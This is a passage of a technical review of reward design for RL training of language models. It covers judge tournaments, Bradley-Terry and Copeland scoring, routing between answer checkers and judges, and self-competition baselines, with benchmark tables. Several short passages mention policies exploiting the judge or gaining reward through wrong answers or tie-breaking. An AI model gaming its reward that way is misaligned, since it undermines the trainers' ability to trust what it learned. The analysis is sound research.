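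The list is updated as the policy changes. A new response that is better than everything stored is added at the top, and one that is worse than everything stored is added at the bottom. If three or more new responses rank between the same two neighboring stored responses, a middle one is added there. A stored response between the two ends is removed if no new response has ranked next to it for three epochs. Over four epochs, the average list grew from 4 responses to about 7.5, and the policy's own later responses took most of the top places. The updating seems to matter, since freezing the list after the first epoch lowered the average score on four chat and writing benchmarks from 57.3 to 55.0.

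A control confirms that the judge uses the text of the stored responses. When it saw only their labels, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday prompts, fell from 82.8 to 51.9.

The method would be harder to apply to long reasoning because each placement call contains the whole stored list as well as the new response. This is feasible when responses are at most 4,096 tokens, but just two complete traces from Zhou and colleagues' policy were too long for their judge.

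### Live opponents

Traces in a group finish at different times, so waiting for the longest one before judging wastes time. Zhou and colleagues start judging as soon as two traces have finished. They compare each new trace with up to three earlier ones, those that currently have the best, worst and median win rates.

In a group of eight, the first trace has nobody to meet, the second meets one opponent and the third meets two. Each of the remaining five meets three. The total is

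$$0 + 1 + 2 + 5 \times 3 = 18$$

calls instead of 28. For larger groups the number grows in proportion to the group, at 3N−6, so sixteen traces need 42 calls instead of 120.

The drawback is that ten of the 28 pairs in a group of eight are never compared, so the traces face different opponents and their win rates are no longer comparable. Suppose there are four traces and only three comparisons: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D. B and C both have a win rate of 1/2, so a reward based on raw win rates would treat them as equal. But B beat C and lost only to the unbeaten A, while C's only win was over D, which has no wins.

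### Estimating strength

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each trace a strength $b_i$ and assumes that the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(b_i-b_j))}$$

If two traces are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger trace's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

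Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. On a small set of comparisons this can break down. A has never lost, so raising its strength always makes the verdicts slightly more probable, and the best value is infinite. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large strengths and minimise

$$L(b) = -\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\, o_{ij} \log P(i \text{ beats } j) + (1-o_{ij}) \log P(j \text{ beats } i) \,\big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i^2$$

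The first sum counts each comparison twice, once from each side, because of the mirroring described earlier. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fitted strengths mean:

$$b_i = 2\sum_{j} \big(o_{ij} - P(i \text{ beats } j)\big)$$

where the sum runs over the opponents that trace i met. A trace's strength is twice the difference between the points it won and the points the model expected it to win against those opponents.

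For the four traces above, the solution is about 0.72 for A, 0.14 for B, −0.14 for C and −0.72 for D. B shows how this works. The model gives it a 36% chance against A and a 57% chance against C, so it expects 0.93 points. B won one point, which is 0.07 more than expected, and doubling that gives 0.14. C fell short by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues then rescale the strengths so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives these rewards:

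| Trace | Wins and losses | Win rate | Fitted strength | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–0 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| B | 1–1 | 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| C | 1–1 | 1/2 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| D | 0–1 | 0 | −0.72 | 0 |

The penalty keeps the estimates cautious. The fitted model gives A only an 81% chance of beating D, which is reasonable after three verdicts. But the rescaling undoes this, because the best trace always gets 1 and the worst 0, no matter how close their estimates are.

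The model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each trace a single strength, and no set of strengths can make B likely to beat C, C likely to beat D, and D likely to beat B. When the judge has compared every pair of traces, the fitted strengths also put the traces in the same order as their win rates, so B, C and D would still tie in the first example.

### Counting majorities

The Copeland score, which comes from voting theory, is the number of opponents a trace beats minus the number that beat it. In the first example, A scores 3 and the others score −1 each. If the judge gives one verdict for every pair, the score is the win rate $w_i$ on a different scale, $(N-1)(2w_i-1)$, and GRPO computes the same advantages from either.

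The Copeland score and the win rate can disagree when the judge compares each pair several times. Suppose that in eight comparisons per pair, X beats both Y and Z by 5 to 3, while Y beats Z by 8 to 0. By Copeland score, X is first with 2, followed by Y with 0 and Z with −2. By win rate, Y is first with 69% and X second with 63%. The Copeland score counts a narrow majority as a full win, which suits a judge whose slight preferences are reliable. The win rate reflects the margin, so a close result that could easily have gone the other way counts for less.

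*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of the Copeland score, which is the number of opponents a response beats. It compares this with another measure of how strongly a judge prefers a response, the probability the judge assigns to the letter A or B. That probability works poorly with judges that reason first, because the written analysis has all but settled the choice before the judge reaches the letter, so the probability is close to 0 or 1.

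For an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, replacing the letter's probability with the number of wins raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.4% to 36.4%, with GPT-5 as the final evaluator. The score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, rose only from 44.8% to 45.6%.

Wang and colleagues also repair cycles instead of leaving them as ties. The judge votes eight times on each pair, and a program looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, a principle known as the Kemeny rule. If B beat C by 8 to 0, C beat D by 7 to 1, and D beat B by 5 to 3, the program would choose the order B, C, D, which contradicts six votes and overrides only the narrowest majority, D over B. With one vote per pair, breaking the cycle at any of its three points would contradict one vote, so the choice would be arbitrary. Voting and repair together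 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.4% to 37.8% but required eight times as many judge calls.

A second version of their method compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses and counts how many it beats. The average reward can then rise as the policy improves. With eight references, this takes fewer judge calls than comparing every pair of responses only when the group has more than 17 responses. Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to save calls, but their main experiments used eight responses and eight references, which takes 64 comparisons instead of 28. Fixed references can also become so easy that every response beats all of them, in which case the rewards are equal and every response has zero advantage.

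### Costs and results

*RankBuffer* provides the broadest comparison under the same conditions. The policy was Qwen3-8B, the group size was eight, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was both the training judge and the evaluator. The score is an average over four chat and writing benchmarks. Calls per group is the total of successful calls divided by the 4,000 groups in each run.

| Reward | Calls per group | Judge tokens (millions) | Average score |
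|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores (GRPO) | 7.8 | 25 | 53.1 |
| RankBuffer | 9.2 | 89 | 57.3 |
| Tournament-GRPO, three repeats | 21.0 | 157 | 56.8 |
| ArenaRL, both orders | 25.3 | 155 | 57.5 |
| Round robin, ranked by win rate | 25.8 | 188 | 56.4 |
| Round robin, RRC win counts | 26.0 | 201 | 57.7 |
| RRC, seven fixed references | 54.7 | 201 | 51.6 |

The two round robins make the same comparisons and turn them into nearly the same rewards, yet their scores differ by 1.3 points, so that gap is a useful gauge of noise. RankBuffer, Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL all score between them, so the table gives no good reason to prefer any of these on quality. All of them beat individual scoring by more than three points, although the same model supplied the rewards and evaluated the results.

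The differences in calls and tokens are clearer. RankBuffer made about a third as many calls as a round robin, but its token savings were smaller because each call contains several stored responses. The two RRC rows have identical token totals even though one made twice as many calls, so at least one total is probably wrong. RankBuffer still used less than half as many tokens as the other round robin.

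The fixed references did worse than individual scoring. They were the Nectar responses, whereas Wang and colleagues' own experiments used samples from a reference policy, and a modern policy may already produce better responses than Nectar's. The growth at the top of RankBuffer's lists is consistent with this.

In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared call counts and times for agents on Open-Travel, with groups of sixteen and Qwen3-Max as the training judge. The call counts match one training step with eight groups, and the times presumably cover the same step.

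| Reward | Judge calls | Judge tokens (millions) | Time | Open-Travel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores (GRPO) | 128 | 0.29 | 57 min | 16.4% |
| Pref-GRPO, round robin | 960 | 3.87 | 2 h 2 min | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL, seeded bracket | 240 | 1.52 | 1 h 16 min | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow | 248 | 1.97 | 1 h 22 min | 55.4% |

With sixteen traces per group, the bracket clearly needs fewer judge calls than round robin. The count of 240 assumes one call per comparison, though, and judging both orders would double it. The scores don't fairly compare the two formats, because Pref-GRPO started from a fine-tuned model and its judge was given only final answers, while ArenaRL started without fine-tuning and its judge was also given the reasoning. The earlier test with groups of eight is better evidence, and the two formats scored almost the same in it.

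The number of calls does not predict training time well. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, individual scoring with eight calls per prompt took 11.5 hours on average. A single knockout with seven calls took 59.7 hours, and each further repeat added only three to five hours. Most of the extra time therefore came from something other than the number of calls, perhaps longer reports from the policy. A knockout also has to finish one round before the next can start. Live opponents avoid that wait, but Zhou and colleagues' training steps still took 25% longer with them than with a round robin (13.0 against 10.4). The policy in the live run wrote long traces, which may account for some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' live scheme is the only one of these tournament schemes developed for mathematical reasoning, where it performed about as well as the full round robin.

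### Rewarding individual steps

ArenaFlow's much higher score comes from using more of what the judge writes. It runs the same seeded bracket as ArenaRL, but the judge also names the steps that decided each comparison in the winner's favour. Step k of trace i then gets its own advantage:

$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of the whole trace and $g_i^k$ runs from 0 for a step the judge never named to about 1 for the most important one. Steps that decided later rounds count for more, since the opponents there were stronger. In a trace with an advantage of 1.5, the most important step gets about 3 and an unremarkable one gets 1.5. Traces with a negative advantage stay as they are. Ordinary GRPO would give every step the same advantage.

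Three human annotators checked the judge's choice of steps in 200 comparisons. The judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed steps and wrongly chosen ones, was 79.5 out of 100.

The judge also records reusable strategies from the comparisons, and the system adds the most useful ones to later prompts. Removing this memory lowered the Open-Travel score from 55.4% to 41.2%, while removing the step rewards lowered it to 48.6%.

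## Combining a judge with an answer checker

Trip planning and report writing have no answer checker, so the tournament has to supply the whole reward. In mathematics and programming, a checker can determine whether the final answer is correct more reliably than a judge can. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) measured how well a reward model, which scores responses without writing an analysis, separates correct from wrong responses in groups that contain both. In the median group, a randomly chosen correct response had a 92% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen wrong one. In about a fifth of groups the chance was 70% or lower, so training on these scores alone would sometimes reinforce errors that a checker would catch.

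The simplest combination adds the judge's score to the checker's. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this kind of sum on video-editing agents, adding a judge's scores for individual turns to the reward at a fixed weight. After 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. The system cut off 44.1% of the trained agent's attempts before they were complete, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on results alone. Reducing the weight during training avoided these problems. With that change, the average score on three types of task was 0.568, against 0.559 for results alone, and the gain over the untrained model on a fourth type was 0.141, against 0.050.

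But fading out the judge removes it late in training, when groups with only correct answers are most common. Other designs keep the judge throughout training and limit what its verdicts can change.

### Routing whole groups

Zhou and colleagues choose between the checker and the judge separately for each group of traces. If the checker's rewards differ within a group, they use those rewards and leave out the judge. If the rewards are all equal, they replace them with the results of a tournament in which the judge compares the traces. The judge therefore never compares a correct trace with a wrong one from the same group, so it cannot rank the wrong one higher.

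The policy was Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, and the main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematical proof. The score below is an average over six problem sets, four in competition mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one in programming. The number of judge calls is an average over all groups, including those never sent to the judge.

| Reward | Groups judged | Judge calls per group | Step time (checker only = 100) | Average score |
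|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 0% | 0 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Individual scores, every group | 100% | 8 | 24 | 47.3 |
| Round robin, every group | 100% | 28 | 59 | 51.6 |
| Individual scores, routed | 47% | 3.8 | 60 | 51.3 |
| Round robin, routed | 45% | 12.5 | 59 | 53.5 |
| Live opponents, routed | 43% | 7.7 | 73 | 53.9 |

The best version, which uses live opponents and Bradley-Terry strengths, scored 7.6 points higher than the checker alone. It improved on all six benchmarks, by 5.0 to 12.9 points. It gained 5.5 points on programming, although the training data contained no programming problems.

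Training steps were 27% shorter with live opponents and 41% shorter with a routed round robin. The checker-only system discards uniform groups and has to generate new ones to fill each update, which takes longer than judging them. These times leave out the cost of the extra hardware that runs the judge. (The very short steps in the second row come from a policy that wrote much shorter responses.)

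Both systems use 60 groups per update, so the higher scores do not come from having more groups to learn from. In the checker-only run all 60 have mixed results, whereas with routing about 33 do and the judge ranks the other 27. The policy trained with routing scored higher even though it learned from fewer checked comparisons per update. The judge's groups come from the problems that are easiest and hardest for the policy, which checker-only training never uses.

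Routing itself probably helps too, but the evidence is thinner. The fair comparison is between the two round robins, where routing raised the average from 51.6 to 53.5 with fewer than half the judge calls. The unrouted version scored higher on AIME 2026 (56.9 to 54.6) and was level on the science questions. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem can move the score by more than three points. The judge in the unrouted version also had the correct answer in its prompt, so that version had a form of answer checking too.

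Because the reward comes from either the checker or the judge, a trace's advantage depends heavily on the other traces in its group. Suppose a group of eight contains a correct but badly argued trace. If exactly one of the other seven is wrong, the checker sets the reward, and the trace gets an advantage of +0.38, like every other correct trace. If all eight are correct, the judge sets the reward, and the trace gets −1.53 if it loses every comparison in a round robin without ties or cycles. Lucky guesses in mixed groups still earn the full reward for a correct answer.

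### A judge 85 times larger than the policy

A judge with 685 billion parameters can recognise good mathematics that an 8-billion-parameter policy cannot. The policy may therefore learn from the judge's preferences much as it would from a stronger model's solutions, which may explain some of the 7.6-point gain. Size alone is not enough, since the same judge raised the average by only one point when it scored each trace individually and its scores replaced the checker.

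Zhou and colleagues also tried two general-purpose judges, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with live opponents. Training with either one gave substantially better results than the checker alone, though the larger judges were more consistent in their preferences. The method therefore probably does not depend on a judge that specializes in proofs. But even the smaller of the two has 15 times as many parameters as the policy, although it uses only about 10 billion of them per token, so these runs cannot show how well the method would work with a judge no stronger than the policy.

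Evidence about smaller judges comes from other tasks. *Teach-to-Reason* used a 4-billion-parameter judge to train policies of 2 and 4 billion parameters, and a method for software agents has the policy judge itself. In both cases, the judge still has information the policy lacks, such as the correct answer.

### A bonus that keeps the sign

Routing does not use the judge when a group has mixed results. Han and colleagues use the judge for those groups too, but only to adjust the size of each advantage, while the sign comes from the checker.

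A malformed output gets a base reward of 0, a wrong answer 1 and a correct answer 2. The raw advantage $a_i$ is this reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The judge compares trace $i$ with ten reference traces written by a second model, the Teacher. The win rate $s_i$ is the share of these comparisons that trace $i$ wins.

The method splits the group into traces with positive and negative raw advantages and standardises the win rates within each part:

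$$p_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

It then adds a multiple of $p_i$ to the raw advantage:

$$a_i^{\text{final}} = a_i + \eta\, p_i, \qquad \eta = \alpha \min_j \frac{|a_j|}{|p_j|}$$

Each part has its own η. The minimum runs over the traces in that part whose bonus pulls them toward zero, and α is a safety factor of 0.9. Consider a group with two correct and two wrong answers:

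| Trace | Answer | Raw advantage | Win rate | $p_i$ | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.5 | 0.8 | +1 | 0.95 |
| B | correct | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.05 |
| C | wrong | −0.5 | 0.6 | +1 | −0.05 |
| D | wrong | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.95 |

The correct traces have a mean win rate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives $p_i$ values of +1 and −1. For both parts, η is 0.9 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.45. Trace C beat more references than B, but the update makes B slightly more likely and C slightly less likely.

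The bonus cannot change the sign of a raw advantage, whatever the win rates, because η is chosen so that the bonus cancels at most a share α of that advantage. At least a tenth of it always remains. If a part contains only one trace, or all its win rates are equal, the bonus is zero.

Standardising can magnify errors when the judge is unreliable. With two traces in a part, $p_i$ is always +1 for one and −1 for the other, however small the difference between them. If B had won seven of its ten comparisons instead of four, it would still get 0.05 and A would still get 0.95. A single mistaken verdict can therefore decide which of two correct traces gets nearly all the reinforcement.

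### Restoring a signal in uniform groups

When all the base rewards in a group are equal, the win rates have to supply the signs as well. Subtracting the average win rate would make every below-average trace less likely, even one that is only marginally worse than the rest. Han and colleagues instead look for a cut-off that separates clearly worse traces. Traces with win rates at or below the cut-off form the negative side. The method picks the highest cut-off at which

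$$\text{sum of win rates below} < \gamma \times \text{sum of win rates above}$$

where γ is 0.3 and the trace at the cut-off counts as below. Suppose the win rates are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With only the last trace below, the test compares 0.3 with 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and passes. With the last two below, it compares 0.7 with 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33 and fails. The negative side therefore contains only the last trace.

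Subtracting the mean of 0.45 gives 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The third trace is on the positive side but has a negative value, so the method adds a constant to every value on that side, then subtracts the new mean from all four values. It uses the smallest constant that leaves no trace with the wrong sign. Here the constant is 0.2, which gives 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and −0.15. Their mean is 0.15, so the final advantages are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3.

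If no cut-off passes, every trace in the group gets zero advantage. For example, win rates of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 fail the test because 1.0 is far more than 0.3 × 1.2. The test is easier to pass in groups of sixteen, the size used in the experiments. A group with thirteen traces at 0.5 and three at 0.4 passes comfortably, and in training the method found a cut-off for nearly all uniform groups. This branch does not rescale the advantages, so small differences in win rate give small advantages, about +0.02 and −0.08 in the group of sixteen.

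Han and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately with the 2-billion-parameter policy. These are their accuracies averaged over six sets of open-ended questions about chest X-rays:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Base reward only | 25.8% |
| Base reward and bonus in mixed groups | 27.6% |
| Base reward and win rates in uniform groups | 37.1% |
| Base reward plus win rate, added directly | 34.3% |
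| Full method | 36.1% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the uniform groups. When the bonus in mixed groups was the only addition, it helped a little but left the policy no better than before training. The full method averages less than the version without the bonus, but only because of one test set of COVID-19 images, where the full method scored 36.8% and the simpler version 45.7%. On the other five sets, the full method averages 36.0% and the simpler version 35.3%. The full method's figures are also averages over three stages of training, so small differences between rows mean little.

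Adding the win rate directly scored 0.7 to 3.0 points below the full method on all six sets. A wrong answer cannot outrank a correct one under this sum, because the win rate is at most 1, but it can get a positive advantage. Suppose a group has one correct trace with a win rate of 0.1 and three wrong ones with win rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The rewards are 2.1, 1.9, 1.1 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.55, so the best wrong trace gets an advantage of +0.35. The sign-preserving bonus would give it −0.025. Direct addition also restores a signal in uniform groups, which probably explains why it still beats the base reward by more than eight points.

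The sign is only as reliable as the checker. A fifth of the training questions were open-ended, and for those the checker was the same 4-billion-parameter model that compared the traces. If its reply was malformed, the program counted the answer as correct unless the reply contained a recognisable "no". The method also needs many calls, since sixteen traces with ten references each take 160 comparisons per question.

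### Ranking attempts with the same outcome

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to software agents. The agent receives a bug report and a code repository, searches and edits files for up to 40 steps, and submits a fix. The repository's tests are the checker. The paper's method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, sorts the eight attempts at each task into passes and failures, and compares attempts only within each set.

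The judge is the current policy with a different prompt. It reads the bug report, a correct reference fix and a condensed record of two attempts. The record lists commands, edits and their results but leaves out the agent's private reasoning, so the judge compares what the agent did. If both attempts failed, the judge is instructed to decide which came closer to the real bug, gathered useful evidence and made sensible edits. If both succeeded, it compares their efficiency and how likely they are to break something else.

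The judge names a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley-Terry fit, in which strong preferences count for more, turns the verdicts into scores. The method then converts these into a value $q_i$ between −1 and 1, and the reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q_i & \text{if the attempt passed} \\ a_0 q_i & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

A passing attempt gets a reward of at least $1 - a_1$ and a failing one gets at most $a_0$, so every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one as long as $a_0 + a_1$ is less than 1. In the main experiments, $a_0$ was 0.15 and $a_1$ was 0, so the judge ranked only the failing attempts.

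For example, suppose four failed attempts have standardised scores of 1.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.1. The method treats scores within 0.5 of zero as too close to distinguish, so the middle two attempts get no reward. It compresses the other two scores, centres them and rescales them to +1 and −1. The final rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15.

The effect of a bound on the reward depends on the update. Wu and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts and do not rescale the result. The best of these four failures gets an advantage of 0.2, compared with 1 for a lone success among four. GRPO would divide by the standard deviation and give the best failure 1.41, close to the 1.73 of a lone success. The bound would then have almost no effect in groups where every attempt fails.

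The bound also keeps successes scored above failures, but a failure can still have a positive advantage. If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125. A failure with the maximum reward of 0.15 is above that average, so the update makes it slightly more likely. Its advantage is only about 0.03, but *Teach-to-Reason* would not allow a failure any positive advantage.

| Policy and number of updates | SWE-bench Verified: tests only | With self-judging | SWE-bench-Live Lite: tests only | With self-judging |
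|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Both benchmarks consist of real software issues. The gains are small but appear in every comparison. On a third benchmark, which uses command-line tasks, self-judging added two to four successes in 267 attempts. The smallest gain on SWE-bench Verified, 1.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, is within the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model.

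Two checks make it less likely that chance or extra computation explains the gain. Random rewards of the same size left accuracy at 30.9%, so the rankings mattered. Judging made training about 20% slower, but ordinary training reached only 32.1% even with 48% more updates, compared with 33.2% for self-judging.

The judge was not very accurate. Measured against the verdicts of Kimi K2.5, another company's model, its F1 score was about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Agreement fell somewhat later in training. A judge no larger than the policy can still provide a useful signal, at least when it can compare against a correct fix.

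### Judging only correct answers

Other designs do the opposite and use the judge only on correct answers. *SCOPE-RL* gives wrong answers zero and correct ones a quality score that reflects useful steps, local flaws and conciseness. *ReCode* (2025) adds a reward for good reasoning only if the program passes its tests. *PAPO* (2026) limits the judge to correct responses because its developers had seen policies gain reward through wrong ones. It calculates one advantage from correctness and another from rubric scores among the correct responses, then adds them. The sum can still be negative for a correct response. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of only +0.38 for correctness, and a rubric score one standard deviation below average brings its total to −0.62.

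Correct traces differ enough to be worth ranking. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) compared pairs of correct traces for 126 problems. Each pair contained the traces that agreed most and least with the other attempts. Spurious reasoning was more common in the low-agreement traces, occurring in 35% of them.

| Design | Mixed groups | All correct | All wrong |
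|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Arena* | Checker only | Judge ranks | Judge ranks |
| *Teach-to-Reason* | Checker sets signs, judge adjusts sizes | Judge ranks | Judge ranks |
| Behavioral Self-Rewarding, main version | Tests, plus judge's ranking of failures | No signal | Judge ranks |
| *SCOPE-RL*, judged stage | Judge scores correct traces | Judge scores | No signal |

For software agents, ranking failures seems to work better than ranking successes. Wu and colleagues got 33.2% when the judge ranked only failures, 32.0% when it ranked only successes and 33.1% when it ranked both. Ranking only successes also reduced the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts from 45.0% to 44.0%, whereas ranking failures raised it to 46.6%. These differences are small, and an agent that fails most of its tasks has far more failures to learn from, so the result could be different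 for a policy that already solves most of its problems.

### Rewarding the better of several wrong answers

When every answer in a group is wrong, ranking the traces usually makes some wrong ones more likely. The main reason to rank them anyway is that such groups are common and would otherwise be wasted. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a training run in which nearly 45% of groups of sixteen were entirely wrong early on, and about 35% still were at the end.

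Wrong traces can also differ greatly in how much useful reasoning they contain. *CAPO* (2025) describes two failed solutions to the same problem. One included the correct observation that certain numbers had to be equal but ended with an off-by-one error, while the other used an irrelevant method from the start. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a judge that evaluates individual steps to distinguish such traces. Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this improved average performance on nine reasoning benchmarks, though scores on some of them did not improve.

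In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a failed output should never get a positive advantage. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate two candidate solutions. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct solution higher and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one group the average reward was −1.125, so an output that rated the wrong solution higher and received a reward of −1 got an advantage of +0.125. Such outputs made up 18% of an early GRPO batch.

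Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$b = \max\big(R_{\min},\ \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)\big)$$

With $R_{\min}$ at 0, an output with a reward of −1 gets an advantage of −1, and an output with a reward of −2 gets −2. The update discourages both, but it discourages the worse one more. Once the average reward reaches $R_{\min}$, the baseline is the ordinary group average.

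The results are mixed. Training a model on programming solutions made it less accurate at judging such solutions (67.1% to 65.5%) but more accurate at judging mathematics (60.2% to 61.7%). Training on mathematics lowered accuracy on mathematics from 63.0% to 61.5% and barely changed accuracy on programming (47.0% to 47.2%). Discouraging every sampled output also shifts probability to outputs that the policy did not sample, which are not necessarily better.

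Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how rewarding a mediocre output can delay learning of the best one. In their simplest model, each output has its own adjustable score, which grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The advantages are similar, 1.64 and 1.44, but the mediocre output's score grows about 175 times as fast because the policy produces it far more often. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the best output becomes even rarer at first. The delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts rare enough.

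They also tested this on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with prompts that set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the stricter reward. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and neither with the stricter reward.

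Whether partial credit helps depends partly on how similar the mediocre output is to the best one. In Shang and colleagues' theory, outputs can share features, so reinforcing one also raises the probability of others like it. Reinforcing a mediocre output that resembles the best one need not hinder learning, but reinforcing one with opposing features makes the delay worse. The theory covers a much simpler policy than a language model, but it suggests that a judge should score wrong traces by how closely their reasoning resembles a correct solution. The trace with the off-by-one error shares most of its steps with a correct solution, so making it more likely should help. Numerical closeness, which swayed the judge in the quiz problem from *Reasoning Arena*, is a poor measure of how close the reasoning is to a correct solution.

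Routing with GRPO gives a judge's mistaken preference a large effect on training. In a round robin without ties or cycles, the top-ranked of eight wrong traces gets an advantage of +1.53, while a correct answer in a group where three of eight are correct gets only +1.29. The weaker incentives of Wu and colleagues, or the clipped baseline of Garg and colleagues, would limit the damage from a bad verdict.

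A policy has the most opportunity to exploit the judge on hard problems, because the checker can correct the policy only when a right answer appears. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight answers are entirely wrong, and the judge alone determines what the policy learns from those groups. If training on the judge's verdicts then lowers the success rate to 0.1%, the share of entirely wrong groups rises to 99%.

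## Why a model's earlier self can serve as a baseline

Comparing the policy with an earlier version of itself can show whether it is improving, which a ranking within a group cannot do. Using an earlier self as a baseline predates reasoning models. It covers two techniques, because researchers use the word "baseline" in two senses.

### Subtracting a number or beating an opponent

In the first sense, a baseline b is a number that the update subtracts from the reward. Write ∇ log π(y) for the change in the policy's parameters that makes output y more likely. The expected update is

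$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline drops out because probabilities always sum to 1. Any b that doesn't depend on the sampled output leaves the expected update unchanged, but a good choice reduces noise. With rewards of 100 and 101 and no baseline, every sampled output gets a large push upward, and the small difference between them shows only after many samples. Subtracting 100.5 turns the rewards into −0.5 and +0.5. (GRPO's group average includes the output's own reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected update slightly but keeps its direction.)

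In the second sense, the baseline is an opponent, and the reward is +1 for beating it and −1 for losing. This can change which strategy is best. Suppose a safe strategy always scores 60, while a risky one scores 100 four times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 40. If the baseline scores 70, subtracting that from every score leaves the safe strategy 20 points ahead on average. But if the reward depends on beating the baseline, the safe strategy always gets −1 and the risky one does better, averaging −0.2.

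A model's earlier policy can serve as a baseline in two ways. As Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues explain in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023), self-critical training subtracts the score that a current or past policy gets on the same problem from the model's own score, while self-competition turns the comparison into a win or a loss.

### Beating past scores

Programs such as AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against themselves, which gave them an opponent of about their own strength. They would have learned nothing from an opponent that always won or always lost, just as a model learns nothing from a group of traces with equal rewards. Single-player puzzles have no opponent, so in *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) used the player's own recent scores as one.

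The agent packed boxes into the smallest possible container, and a perfect packing scored 1. The program kept the last 250 scores and set a threshold at a chosen percentile of them. A perfect score or any score above the threshold earned +1, and a score below it earned −1. Other ties earned +1 or −1 at random, because an agent that won every tie could collect rewards without improving.

The percentile sets the strength of the opponent. At the 50th, the agent beats it about half the time, and at the 75th only a quarter of the time. The 75th percentile worked best during training on puzzles with ten boxes, but the 50th did better on larger ones. With 20 boxes in three dimensions, the trained network, choosing moves without search, averaged 0.850 at the 50th percentile and 0.840 at the 75th, compared with 0.769 when the raw score was the reward. In two dimensions, the 50th percentile barely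 beat the raw score (0.948 against 0.946), and the 75th did worse.

One threshold for all puzzles works only if they are about equally hard. Otherwise a good solution to a hard puzzle counts as a loss and a poor solution to an easy one as a win. The box puzzles were similar enough for this not to matter, but mathematics problems vary far more in difficulty.

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, avoided this problem by keeping a separate record for each task. Their agent, MuZero-RC, decides how coarsely to compress each frame of a video. It has to make the picture as good as possible without exceeding a size limit. For every combination of video and limit, the program stores moving averages of the agent's past picture quality and of how far it overshot the limit.

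If the new attempt or the average is over the limit, the agent gets +1 for overshooting by no more than the average and −1 for overshooting by more. If both are within the limit, it gets +1 for matching or beating the average quality and −1 otherwise. The average then moves nine tenths of the way to the new result:

$$\text{new average} = 0.1 \times \text{old average} + 0.9 \times \text{latest result}$$

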